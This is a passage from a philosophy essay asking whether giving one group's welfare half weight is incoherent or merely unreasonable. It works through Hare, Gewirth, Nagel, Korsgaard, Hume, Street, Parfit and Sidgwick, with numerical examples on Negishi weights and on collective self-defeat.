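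Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed in 1996 that the teacher should look for the single preference that changes his three existing ones as little as possible. If he measures the change by adding up squared differences, the answer is the average of 4, −3 and −2, which is −⅓, so he drives. They also require the measure to treat the three situations alike, and this is where equal weights come in. Suppose the students belong to group B and the teacher counts changes to their preferences at half. He then has to find the x that minimizes

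(x − 4)² + ½(x + 3)² + ½(x + 2)²

which is 0.75, so he cycles. His prescription is still the same for all three situations, as universalizability demands. Rabinowicz says that a partial measure would go against the spirit of universalizability, and most readers will agree, but Weber accepted only the letter.

Even an impartial measure need not lead to utilitarianism. If the three preferences were 6, 0 and −3, minimizing the squared differences would give the average, 1, but minimizing the plain differences would give the middle value, 0. Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why the utilitarian answer comes from squared differences. Squaring gives extra weight to large departures from any one person's preference, so it seems to build in a concern for fairness that utilitarians don't share.

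He also considers Daniel Elstein's suggestion that the teacher extend every preference, rather than just one, to all three situations and treat each as a consideration for or against cycling. Every situation then contains the same conflict, 4 − 3 − 2, which the teacher settles by ordinary balancing. This is closer to what Hare had in mind. A teacher who gave the students' considerations half their strength would get 4 − 1.5 − 1 = 1.5 in every situation, and so would still treat all three alike.

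Weber also has a simpler way out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare held that anyone can avoid the constraints of morality by declining to moralize. Weber can keep counting group B at half weight as long as she doesn't claim that she ought to. She would give up the right to tell other governments what they ought to do, but she would accept and refuse the same policies as before.

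### From needing freedom to having a right to it

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to remove this way out in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He started from action itself, which nobody can decline for long. The argument has three stages in his own summary, which Toddington quotes, and it is easier to examine in five steps:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I can't act for any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
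3. I must therefore claim a right to freedom and well-being.
4. I must claim this right for the sufficient reason that I am an agent with purposes.
5. I must therefore accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth used "well-being" to mean the conditions people need to act successfully, such as life and health. His conclusion is the Principle of Generic Consistency, which, as Bauhn states it, requires agents to act in accord with their own rights to freedom and well-being and those of the people they affect.

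If the argument works, it excludes weights attached to group membership, which Hare's universalizability allowed. Suppose Weber claims her rights on the ground that she belongs to group A. She must then say that she would lack them if she belonged to group B. But as a member of B she would still be an agent who needs freedom and well-being, so by the third step she would still have to claim those rights.

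Critics have focused on the step from needing something to having a right to it. If two castaways have only enough water to save one of them, each will try to get it and can understand why the other does the same. Neither has to think that the other has a duty to hold back. Gewirth replied that an agent who denied having a right to what she needs would have to accept that others may take it away. Bernard Williams objected in 1985 that she need not do either, because laying down no rule against interference is not the same as laying down a rule that permits it. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that people can claim rights only where a society has established the relevant kind of rules, which have existed only in some periods of history.

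Even if the castaway does claim a right, she may not have to grant it to anyone else. Andrew Chitty argued that she makes the claim from the standpoint of her own purposes. "For the sake of my purposes, you ought to leave me the water" universalizes to "for the sake of your purposes, I ought to leave you the water". She can agree to both sentences and still take the water, because she is acting on her own purposes.

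Deryck Beyleveld has defended Gewirth for decades. Beyleveld (1991) reconstructed Gewirth's argument, classified all the published criticisms and blamed the resistance largely on misunderstandings of its method. In reply to Chitty, Beyleveld and Bos argue that agents reason from their purposes only because being an agent requires them to take the means to their ends. They hold that this requirement is logical and comes before any question of prudence. They conclude that what follows from it binds agents as agents, and so is not tied to one person's standpoint in the way Chitty supposed.

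This explains why the castaway can't ignore her own need for water. It is less clear that it gives her a reason to care about the other castaway's need, since "every agent must pursue what she needs" can be a requirement of logic while the two of them keep fighting. Similarly, everyone who plays chess must try to win, but this doesn't give either player a reason to let the other win.

Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, acknowledges widespread scepticism about Gewirth's claim and offers an argument that needs only the first and least controversial stage of Gewirth's own. He concludes that people who believe in human rights must interpret them in line with Gewirth's principle or deny that human beings are equal in dignity and rights. This should trouble the many governments that profess human rights but give foreigners less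 weight. Weber, if she is candid, will deny that human beings are equal in this way.

Gewirth's argument makes the strongest case for equality of those considered here, since all agents hold the rights for the same reason. But the rights cover only what people need to act. They would count against treating group A's heart attacks before group B's, but would limit much less how money for concert halls is divided, so a half weight might be permissible there. Gewirth also held that beings with less capacity for agency, such as young children, have rights in proportion to that capacity, so equality holds only among full agents.

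On Gewirth's account, a person who rejects the principle contradicts the fact that she is an agent. David Enoch asks why anyone should care about that, since she might be content to be something very like an agent but without the commitments. In *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, Beyleveld defends the method against Enoch by treating the principle as a strict requirement of an agent's understanding of itself. If he is right, Weber misunderstands what she is. No series of trades would reveal this misunderstanding, because her exchange rate between A's welfare and B's would be the same before and after someone explained it to her.

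### One person among others

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), looked for the inconsistency in how a person thinks of herself. He divided reasons into subjective and objective ones. Korsgaard, in a later discussion of the book, explains the difference using happiness. If each person has a reason to promote her own happiness, the reason is subjective, and my happiness is good for me while yours is good for you. If everyone has a reason to promote anyone's happiness, the reason is objective, and happiness makes a claim on all of us. Nagel argued that every subjective reason must have an objective counterpart:

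1. I am one person among others who are equally real, so I can describe my situation impersonally, leaving out only the fact that this person is me.
2. When I judge that I have a reason to relieve my pain, I accept a justification for relieving it, and this acceptance can move me to act.
3. I must be able to make the same judgment about the same person from the impersonal standpoint, with the same acceptance of a justification.
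4. If my reason were purely subjective, the impersonal judgment would lack that acceptance.
5. The reason must therefore be objective, and anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it.

Nagel called the alternative practical solipsism. Unlike an ordinary solipsist, a practical solipsist may believe that other minds exist, but she can't fully apply her own practical judgments to other people. Nagel appealed to the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" A person would usually resent it as well as dislike it, and so would think her pain gave the other person a reason to stop.

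An egoist can answer that she does make the impersonal judgment. She accepts that a certain person has a reason to relieve her own pain, notices that she is that person, and reaches for the aspirin. Nagel replied that if the justification is in the impersonal judgment but only the thought "that's me" moves her, the justification isn't what moves her. Adrian Piper's *Nagel's Internalism* finds more than one way to read this reply. In the same book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Piper argues that we need to re-examine Nagel's claim that impersonal judgments include accepting a justification for acting. The egoist denies this claim, and her denial doesn't seem to require doubting that other people exist.

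*Practical objectivity, freedom and a realistic autonomy*, a chapter in a study of Nagel's philosophy, notes that he was already revising his view of reasons in the preface to the book. By *The View from Nowhere* (1986), according to Marilyn Friedman's *Going Nowhere*, he was trying to give the personal point of view its due while still holding that ethics is objective.

Even if the original argument succeeds completely, it would refute only someone who counts her own pain and ignores everyone else's. Weber's weighting is already impersonal, because it doesn't refer to her. She holds that everyone has a reason to relieve anyone's pain, and that the reason is half as strong if the pain belongs to a member of B. She can hold this from any standpoint, and a member of B who shared her view would accept that the reason to relieve his own toothache is half as strong.

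A defender of Nagel could reply that a man with toothache doesn't experience his reason for seeing a dentist as half a reason. If the objective reason has to be as strong as the subjective one, his pain can't be discounted. But this argument needs a further premise about how the strength of a reason carries over from one standpoint to the other, and Weber can say that B members overrate the importance of their own pain. This sounds absurd to most of us, but the absurdity lies in her view of pain, not in any failure to see herself as one person among others.

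### Can a reason be private?

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), agreed that consistency alone can't take anyone from her own reasons to other people's. It can force me to admit that your desires are reasons for you in just the way that mine are for me, but it can't make me share in them. She drew the lesson that philosophers should stop assuming that reasons start out private. Her argument has two halves, one about a person's relation to herself and one about her relation to others:

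1. A reflective being can't simply act on a desire, because she can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason.
2. She answers by appeal to her practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as parent, doctor or citizen.
3. She needs some such identity only because she is a reflective being, so in valuing any of them she must value her own humanity.
4. Reasons are public by nature, as the meanings of words are.
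5. The value of her humanity therefore can't be a reason for her alone, and she must value other people's humanity as well.

The comparison with words comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that there can't be a language only one person could understand. A word has meaning only if there is a difference between using it rightly and using it wrongly, and a purely private speaker would have no such difference to go by. Korsgaard thought the same was true of reasons. She pointed out that if you call my name, I can't hear it as mere noise. I will normally stop, and if I walk on I will feel that I am ignoring you, so you have already given me a reason to stop.

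The usual objection is that "public" has two meanings here. Wittgenstein's argument, if it succeeds, shows that other people must be able to understand my reasons. Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that my reasons have force for them. The chess players illustrate the difference, since each fully understands the other's reason to win but has no inclination to act on it. The example of the called name doesn't establish the stronger claim either. It shows that we respond to one another, but a person who stops to listen may still refuse the request.

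Accepting publicity in the stronger sense would not by itself give equal weights, because a reason can be both public and weak. In a society where everyone, including the members of group B, treated B's claims as having half the force of A's, those claims would still be reasons for everybody. Korsgaard can answer that the force of any claim comes from the humanity of the person who makes it, and that members of B have as much humanity as anyone. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* quotes a passage on Kant in which she objects to acting as if a reason's being one's own "gave it special weight and force". The same objection applies naturally to giving a reason special weight because it is group A's. But the objection depends on the premise that humanity is the only source of value and that everyone has it equally, which is already an egalitarian view of persons.

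Korsgaard, unlike Hare, says what a person who rejects the conclusion would lose. She argues that when we violate the identities that matter most to us, we lose our integrity and so stop being who we are. For someone who sees herself primarily as a human being among others, this could be a real loss by her own standard. G. A. Cohen, in a reply printed with the lectures, pointed out that a Mafioso can build his identity on a code of strength and honour, and would then lose his integrity by showing mercy. Korsgaard granted that the code does bind him in a way, but held that with enough reflection he would see that he had to give it up. A minister who has spent her career putting her own citizens first is in a similar position. Dropping the half weight would mean giving up part of her identity, while she could keep it without losing anything she recognizes, unless reflection leads her to the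 conclusion Korsgaard expects.

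## Can a weighting be coherent and still unreasonable?

No one has yet shown that Weber, the minister who gives group B's gains half weight, contradicts herself, but most people would still call her unreasonable. Whether they are right depends on an old dispute about what can be unreasonable. Some philosophers hold that only a person's beliefs and the way she pursues her ends can be. Others hold that an end can be unreasonable in itself, however well it fits with everything else she wants.

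### The scratched finger

In *Of the influencing motives of the will* (1739), Hume argued that a passion isn't a copy of anything, so it can't be true or false. Anger is a condition a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. A passion can therefore be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if it leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, Hume thought, the mistake is in the judgment rather than the passion.

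Hume concluded that there is nothing unreasonable in wanting the whole world destroyed rather than getting a scratch on one's finger. He said the same about choosing one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness. His view allows extreme selfishness and extreme selflessness, and Weber's half weight seems mild compared with either.

Many people will protest that Weber offends their reason and not just their feelings. Hume's explanation is that some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we notice them only by their effects and easily mistake them for conclusions of reason. This may well be true of some moral convictions, but not necessarily all. An opponent could reply that when we feel some of Hume's calm passions, we are really recognizing a reason to do something.

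Defenders of money pumps can't be quite as permissive as Hume. He also thought that people don't violate reason when they prefer what they acknowledge to be their lesser good over their greater good. If he was right, the dean's candidate, who pays $60 to end up where he started, isn't irrational. Anyone who calls the candidate irrational already accepts at least one rational constraint on what people want. This doesn't show that rationality also requires equal weights, but it makes it harder to reject that requirement merely because it would constrain people's ends.

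### Caligula and the man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. If he gives everyone else's welfare a negative weight and makes no mistakes of fact or logic, does he have any reason to stop?

Sharon Street argues that Gibbard's Caligula may have no reason to stop torturing people. She defends a form of constructivism on which a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. This leaves more room for criticism than Hume's view, because we can criticize one of a person's ends by appeal to the others. A real tyrant probably also wants friends or an honourable reputation, and these aims may give him reasons to stop, but Gibbard's Caligula has no such conflicting aims. In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference"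 (2009), Street argued that we should imagine such characters in full detail before we judge them, and that they then seem less like people making a mistake than like strange creatures with different concerns. She can still fear Caligula and want to lock him up.

The title of Street's paper refers to an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit described a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit argued that the day of the week gives him no reason to mind less, so his preference is irrational even if he has made no factual mistake. Parfit also imagined someone who weights persons unequally, caring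 greatly about everyone less than a mile away and little about anyone farther off. He thought this dividing line was just as arbitrary.

The Tuesday man is coherent only if he remains indifferent to Tuesday's pains when Tuesday arrives. Suppose he expects a pain of 1 unit on Wednesday and starts to mind Tuesday's pains as soon as Tuesday begins. On Monday he would pay half a unit to exchange the Wednesday pain for 20 units of agony on Tuesday. Early on Tuesday he would pay much more to change back. He would then have paid twice and still face the same pain on Wednesday. Street noted that the earlier and later stages of such a man effectively work against each other.

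She therefore considered a man, Indy, who stays indifferent throughout. Every Tuesday he becomes detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals. He is no longer obviously irrational, because he may not really suffer on Tuesdays. But the philosopher Richard Chappell points out in the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy may be responding to a difference in how pain feels and not to the date. To separate the two, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine. The machine can make him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that he doesn't become detached. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as ever.

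This is a good reply to Street, because she predicted that the appearance of irrationality would fade as we filled in the details. Chappell fills them in and it doesn't fade, at least for him. But he still relies on an intuition, and Street can say that it reflects how much we ourselves care about pain. Parfit also objected that views like hers can't explain why a reason someone will have tomorrow should have any authority over him today. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, answers this objection on behalf of those who base reasons on what people care about.

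### The point of view of the universe

Parfit's example concerns one person's future. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick applied the same reasoning to a single life and to everyone's lives together. A person's good consists of the goods of different moments, and a difference in date alone is no reason to care more about one moment than another. An agent that discounts by date, as in the earlier examples, violates this principle without becoming exploitable. Similarly, universal good consists of the goods of all individuals. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is therefore "of no more importance" than another's, unless more good is likely to result in one case than in the other.

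Sidgwick then added that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not just at some part of it. Together these principles require each of us to give anyone else's good as much weight as our own, except where it is smaller or where we are less sure of knowing or achieving it. He thought careful reflection shows both principles to be self-evident, like the axiom that equals added to equals make equal wholes. He didn't think this of every moral rule; he thought "I ought to keep my promises", for example, needed a justification even if it was true.

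Weber's policy violates these principles, since she builds a clinic that does 10 units of good instead of one that would do 16. She can accept that 16 is more and still deny that she ought to aim at the total. An egoist would deny this too, and Sidgwick admitted that he couldn't refute an egoist who refused to take up the universe's point of view. He also made agreement among careful thinkers a test of self-evidence, so if Weber has thought carefully, her dissent should make us somewhat less certain of the axiom. But it is hard to find anyone who has considered the matter calmly, has nothing to gain from the answer, and says that a stranger's toothache matters half as much because of the stranger's group.

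Sidgwick kept this axiom of benevolence separate from an axiom of justice, that similar cases ought to be treated similarly. It implies that the mere fact that A and B are different people can't make it right for A to treat B in a way that it would be wrong for B to treat A. Their natures or circumstances must differ in some way that reasonably justifies the different treatment. Sidgwick conceded that this axiom doesn't tell us what to do and only places the burden of proof on the person who treats someone in a way she would complain of if it were done to her. Weber therefore has to name a difference between A and B.

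### Beliefs that evidence can remove

People who favour one group usually cite some supposed fact about the other. In "The Idea of Equality" (1962), Bernard Williams noticed that people who discriminate by skin colour seldom cite colour alone, but add that the people they mistreat are insensitive or unintelligent. We can call a weighting derived if it rests on such a belief, and basic if it does not.

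Surgeons once had a derived weighting against newborn babies. Into the 1980s, many operated on them with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed newborns hardly felt pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had smaller stress reactions and fewer complications. Practice changed over the following years, and surgeons didn't need to start caring about babies for that to happen, because they already did. Hume described the same process with fruit. He may long for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, but the longing stops when someone convinces him that it isn't.

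Weber's weighting is basic, while her colleague Moreau's is derived from the belief that treatment does members of B half as much good. The two ministers made identical choices as long as both had settled opinions, but doubt can lead them to choose differently.

Suppose Moreau thinks there is a 20% chance that treatment helps members of B as much as members of A, and an 80% chance that it helps them only 37.5% as much. His effective weight for members of B is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. Researchers then publish three independent studies, each with a result that is four times more likely if the benefits are equal than if they are unequal.

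| Studies published | Moreau's probability that benefits are equal | Moreau's effective weight for B | Weber's weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

An observer can see the difference before the results arrive, because Moreau will pay for the research and Weber won't. Moreau currently expects 10 units from the clinic for group A and 8 from the clinic for group B, so he would build for A. A study that could settle the question would have a 20% chance of showing that B's clinic would bring 16 units, in which case he would gain 6 by switching. The study is therefore worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 units to him. It is worth nothing to Weber, who will build for A whatever it finds.

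The test isn't conclusive. An agent could have a basic preference that happened to respond to medical reports exactly as Moreau does. People also invent beliefs to defend a preference they already have. A minister might say that group B feels less pain, then that B recovers more slowly, then that B would waste the money. If B's weight stays at one half as each claim is disproved, we may fairly conclude that it never rested on any of them. Evidence can still embarrass such a minister, but it would not embarrass Hare's fanatic, who would accept the camps for himself.

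### What makes a difference relevant?

Weber has no such claims to support her weighting. The only difference she can cite to justify the half weight is that the patients belong to group B. Williams thought that this kind of answer was no reason at all. He compared it to the whim of a Caligula-like ruler who decides to execute everyone whose name contains three Rs.

Weber may reply that every justification stops somewhere. An egalitarian who says that pain matters because of how it feels can't give a further reason why feelings matter. The rule that we must treat people equally until someone proves a relevant difference is also a moral rule. If Weber started from her own weighting instead, the egalitarian would have to justify departing from it.

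This reply treats the two views as more equal than they are. The egalitarian's stopping point at least explains something about the case, since a burn is bad because it hurts and would be less bad if it hurt less. Membership in B doesn't change how much the burn hurts or anything else the patient could complain about, any more than moving the burn to a Tuesday would. The egalitarian also has a reason to choose a weight of 1, because nothing has been shown to make one person's welfare count for less. Weber can't say why membership should halve the importance of a burn instead of reducing it by a third, and any figure she chose would be as arbitrary as Parfit's one-mile limit. I think these are good reasons to believe she is wrong, but she can keep her weighting in spite of them without contradicting herself.

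### Where do partial attitudes come from?

A critic can also ask where Weber got her weighting. Suppose she grew up in a town where teachers told children that members of B mattered less. If she had grown up fifty miles away, she would have given everyone equal weight. If she thinks her weighting is a moral truth she has perceived, this ought to worry her, because the teaching would have convinced her whether or not it was true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It shows that someone has less reason to trust a conviction, but not that the conviction is false. The same worry applies to an egalitarian who learned equality at school, unless she has other support for it.

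Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolution discredits partial attitudes but not Sidgwick's axiom. Natural selection explains why people favour themselves, their relatives and those who return favours. It doesn't easily explain the conviction that a distant stranger's good matters as much as one's own, since people who acted on it would help unrelated competitors to reproduce. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concluded that this conviction more likely comes from reasoning.

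But Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, had already used evolution to challenge a much broader view, the realist belief that some truths about value hold independently of anyone's attitudes. If natural selection shaped our judgments without regard to those truths, trusting the judgments is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the course. If realists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truths, they are offering a scientific explanation, and Street thinks there is a better one. Judging that we owe more to our own children led our ancestors to look after theirs, which helped them reproduce whether or not the judgment was true.

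De Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on reasoning to escape these influences. Street denies that reasoning can do this, because reflecting on values always means testing some value judgments against others, and evolution has influenced them all. If we had evolved like social insects, she suggests, we might find it obvious that an individual's survival matters only as far as it serves the community. In 2014, the philosopher Guy Kahane raised the related objection that evolution also explains our conviction that suffering is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits our partiality, he argued, it discredits that conviction too, leaving nothing for an impartial person to weigh.

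Sidgwick remarked that no theory of the origins of moral beliefs had discredited his axioms by showing that their causes tended to make them false. Street's argument requires only that the causes have nothing to do with the truth. Some realists answer that if pain really is bad, then evolution pushed us towards the truth by making us hate it. This answer is consistent, but it assumes that pain is bad. Weber could similarly say that if her own group really does matter more, then whatever made people favour it also pushed them towards the truth.

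Chappell defends realism differently. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), a summary of his replies to Street, he distinguishes the mere possibility of other coherent views from actual disagreement, which he thinks matters more in some circumstances than in others. He also rejects Street's comparison between holding a moral view and holding a lottery ticket. One lottery ticket is as likely to win as the next, but someone who compares Weber's view with an egalitarian's can examine what each implies. They will use their own moral judgments to do this, as Street says, but it isn't clear what else anyone could use.

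Debunking therefore challenges Weber's weighting only if she is a realist about it. If Street is right, there is no independent truth that the weighting could fail to match, and as long as Weber is coherent, she has the reasons that her own values give her. The most thorough version of the argument thus threatens her position less than the limited version that de Lazari-Radek and Singer proposed.

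### Families and fellow citizens

Street cites the judgment that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers as an example of an attitude with an evolutionary explanation. Few parents will give up this judgment when they hear the explanation, and it would be strange if a good theory required them to. An egalitarian has to say how a parent's partiality differs from Weber's.

Sidgwick derived partiality toward those close to us from the aim of universal good. He thought that even someone with that aim should in practice attend mainly to a limited number of people, generally those closest to him. Parents know what their children need and are on hand to provide it, so everyone does better if each family looks after its own. This justifies much of ordinary family life, but it no longer applies when a parent could do more good for a stranger with the same resources.

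Many philosophers think it also misdescribes love. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams (2009) objected that Sidgwick's standpoint separates the theory a person accepts from the dispositions that make up her character. A mother who sat with her sick son because such arrangements were best for the universe would be missing something that most mothers understand. Williams's objection favours the view that being someone's mother is itself a reason to help him, one that doesn't depend on the total good.

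Parfit argued that such partiality can defeat its own purpose. Suppose two parents can each bring 10 units of welfare to their own child or 15 to the other's. If both favour their own, each child gets 10 instead of 15. He took cases like this to show that common-sense morality "fails in its own terms". Adams (1989) strongly disagrees in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, and rejects Parfit's wider case for a more impersonal ethics. At the least, the two parents could agree to help each other's child because each loves their own.

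Relationships may even support some distinctions that look arbitrary. Lloyd (2021) argues in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* that mere nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save. He acknowledges that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss this idea out of hand.

Special obligations to compatriots have some foundation, though a weaker one than those to children. Citizens pay for each other's hospitals, obey the same laws and share responsibility for what their government does. If group B consists of foreigners, Weber can cite these ties as a reason to spend her country's health budget mainly on group A. They give her no reason to favor A if members of B pay the same taxes and live under the same laws.

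Even where B's members are foreigners, these obligations don't amount to a fixed half weight. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle when the money would do more good for a stranger's child, but he may not steal the other child's bicycle to give it to her. Similarly, a government may owe its citizens more help without having any more right to harm foreigners. Weber's formula doesn't distinguish between helping and harming. Under it, a policy that leaves group A 10 units of welfare better off and group B 16 units worse off counts as an improvement, whether the government builds a clinic in one place instead of another or dumps its toxic waste across the border.

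### Negishi weights

Economists who study climate policy have used unequal weights for decades. They use models that divide the world into regions, such as Europe and Africa, to find the policy that maximizes a weighted sum of people's utility. One of the best known, the RICE model that William Nordhaus and Zili Yang published in 1996, uses Negishi weights. These are named after Takashi Negishi, who showed in 1960 that a competitive market outcome maximizes a weighted sum of utilities in which people who gain less from an extra dollar have larger weights.

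Suppose one person consumes $50,000 worth of goods a year and another consumes $5,000. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, as economists often assume, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to the poorer person. Maximizing their total utility with equal weights would therefore mean moving money from the richer person to the poorer until they had the same amount. Negishi weights prevent this by giving the richer person's utility ten times the weight, so that an extra dollar counts the same whoever receives it. Suppose a flood then reduces each person's consumption by a tenth. Both lose the same amount of utility, but the richer person's loss counts ten times as much.

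No exploiter could profit from these weights as long as the modeller keeps them fixed when a poor region grows richer. But the poorer person's utility would still have a weight of a tenth.

In 2011 the economist Elizabeth Stanton criticized the practice on other grounds, arguing that Negishi weights freeze the present distribution of income between regions and build an ethical assumption into the models that most users of the results know nothing about. Defenders reply that without the weights a climate model would mainly recommend enormous transfers from rich countries to poor ones, which governments would never make and which would give them little guidance on how much carbon to cut. Nordhaus has also denied that taking the existing distribution as given means endorsing it. He compared the modeller to a marine biologist, who can study how acidification affects sea creatures without judging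 whether their eating habits are fair.

The defenders derive the weighting largely from a belief about politics, and a critic can accept that belief but dispute that it justifies the weighting. If governments won't make large transfers, a modeller can forbid transfers in the model and give everyone's utility equal weight. The model would no longer imply that Europe should send half its income to Africa, but it would count the full harm that a flood in Africa does to the people who live there.

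## Can other agents make an unequal weighting costly?

Defenders of Negishi weights point out that rich governments would refuse the transfers that equal weights imply. Other agents can also put pressure on someone who weights persons unequally, by trading against that person, holding out for a better bargain or taking away business. These losses can be large, but most come from disagreement and would disappear if all the agents had the same weights, however unequal.

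### The middleman

Two aid agencies, X and Y, supply medicine to groups A and B, which need different drugs. Each crate brings one unit of welfare to the group that needs it. X counts group A's welfare double and Y counts group B's double, so X scores outcomes by 2W<sub>A</sub> + W<sub>B</sub> and Y by W<sub>A</sub> + 2W<sub>B</sub>. Neither cares which agency delivers the medicine. Each agency holds 10 crates for each group.

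A middleman offers X one crate for group A in exchange for 1.9 crates for group B. X accepts because it counts this as a gain of 2 and a loss of 1.9. He then offers Y one crate for group B in exchange for 1.9 crates for group A, and Y accepts because it also counts its trade as a gain of 2 and a loss of 1.9. The middleman leaves with 0.9 crates of each kind. Together, the agencies started with 20 crates for each group and now have 19.1 for each, which both agencies rank as worse.

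| Who trades | Crates for A, B | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20, 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Only X | 21, 18.1 | 60.1 | 57.2 |
| Only Y | 18.1, 21 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| Both | 19.1, 19.1 | 57.3 | 57.3 |

Foresight doesn't help, because X scores 0.1 higher by trading whether or not Y trades, and the same is true of Y. But neither agency is exploitable in the sense required for the money-pump argument. X's own choice raised its score by 0.1, and its loss came from Y's choice, which X never accepted.

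If Y had the same weights as X, it would turn the middleman away, since it would lose 3.8 to gain 1. If both agencies counted everyone equally, both would refuse. Any positive weights that the agencies shared would protect the crates. The two trades together remove medicine from both groups, so at least one of the trades must lower the shared score.

Equal weights don't protect an agency whose neighbour uses different ones. If Y counted everyone equally, the middleman could still drain the agencies' supplies, because their weights would still differ, like the rates used by the hospital's two offices.

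In 1991, David Christensen described a similar case about beliefs, which Easwaran and Stern quote in full in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. A husband thinks the chance of rain is 25%, and his wife thinks it is 50%. A bookie stakes $1 against the husband's $3 that it will rain, and $2 against the wife's $2 that it won't. If it rains, the bookie collects $3 from the husband and pays the wife $2. If it stays dry, the bookie pays the husband $1 and collects $2 from the wife. The couple loses $1 either way, but Christensen saw nothing irrational in their disagreement.

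Easwaran and Stern reply that the couple may still have a reason to agree. In their view, arguments from sure loss apply to any collection of agents that shares a value and can coordinate to serve it. The couple shares a bank account. X and Y share less, but both would rather keep all 40 crates than lose some to a middleman. If they can talk, they have a reason to settle on one exchange rate for dealing with outsiders. A rate of two to one in favour of group A would prevent the loss as well as a rate of one to one.

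Agreement also seems to protect groups of bettors. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2009), in *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?*, described bets that appeared to guarantee a loss to three rational players with the same prior probabilities. They concluded that no such Dutch book can be made, and that one seemed possible only because the odds a player posts were treated as her degree of belief.

### When everyone favours their own

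X and Y can hurt each other without a middleman. Suppose X can give either 3 units of welfare to group A or 4 to group B, while Y can give either 3 to B or 4 to A, perhaps because each agency's warehouse is in the district the other favours.

| X helps | Y helps | Welfare of A, B | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3, 3 | 9 | 9 |
| B | A | 4, 4 | 12 | 12 |
| A | A | 7, 0 | 14 | 7 |
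| B | B | 0, 7 | 7 | 14 |

Whatever Y does, X adds 6 to its own score by helping group A and only 4 by helping group B, so it helps group A. Y helps group B for the same reason. Each group gets 3 units, although the agencies could have produced 4 for each, which both would have preferred. This happens only if the favouritism is strong enough. If each agency counted its favoured group at 1.2 instead of 2, helping that group would add 3.6 and helping the other would add 4, so they would reach the better outcome without any agreement.

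Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a moral theory directly collectively self-defeating when everyone follows it successfully and, as a result, everyone's aims under the theory are worse achieved. This happens to the two parents in the earlier example, who each favour their own child. In Parfit's extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of his own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live, whereas six would live if each saved the other's.

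Parfit thought that love for one's children might make this unavoidable, and that the love was worth having anyway. He was less forgiving of governments, most of which believe that they should put their own citizens first. Suppose ten governments each have a sum of money that would bring 10 units of welfare to their own citizens. If a government spends the money on vaccine research instead, it brings 2 units to the citizens of each of the ten countries. A government that gives foreigners a third of the weight it gives its own citizens scores the research at 2 + ⅓ × 18 = 8, so it spends the money at home. If all ten do this, each country's citizens get 10 units instead of the 20 they would have got if all ten had funded the research. Governments that gave foreigners half weight would have scored the research at 2 + ½ × 18 = 11 and funded it.

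In such cases, Parfit argued, each government should give its own citizens no priority if it believes that enough others will do the same. He defined "enough" as the smallest number whose joint contributions leave each contributor's citizens better off than if nobody had contributed. Here that number is six, because six contributors bring 12 units to every country. Each contributor's citizens would gain 8 units if their government alone dropped out, so the governments need a moral rule to keep them contributing.

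If both agencies count group A double, X still helps group A. Y now does too, because 4 units for group A score 8, while 3 units for group B score only 3. The result is (7, 0), which scores 14 for both agencies. This is the best of the four outcomes by their shared standard, so neither has reason to regret it, even though group B gets nothing.

Parfit's argument works only against theories that give different people different aims. A rule that every government should count its own citizens double does this, so it can be self-defeating. The argument doesn't apply to a rule that every government should count group A double, because that rule gives every government the same aim. Parfit's argument can therefore be used against a system in which each country favours itself and the favours might roughly balance out, but not against one in which the whole world discriminates against group B.

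Someone who pursues only her own interests can still defend the condemned theory by saying that it advises one person at a time and was never meant as a code for everyone. Parfit replied that morality, on most views, is such a code, because it concerns how we should all act. His reply is persuasive against a government that claims its priorities are morally right. It does not apply to a government that merely reports what it prefers, though that government still has the practical problem of the missing vaccine.

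### What could each side do without a deal?

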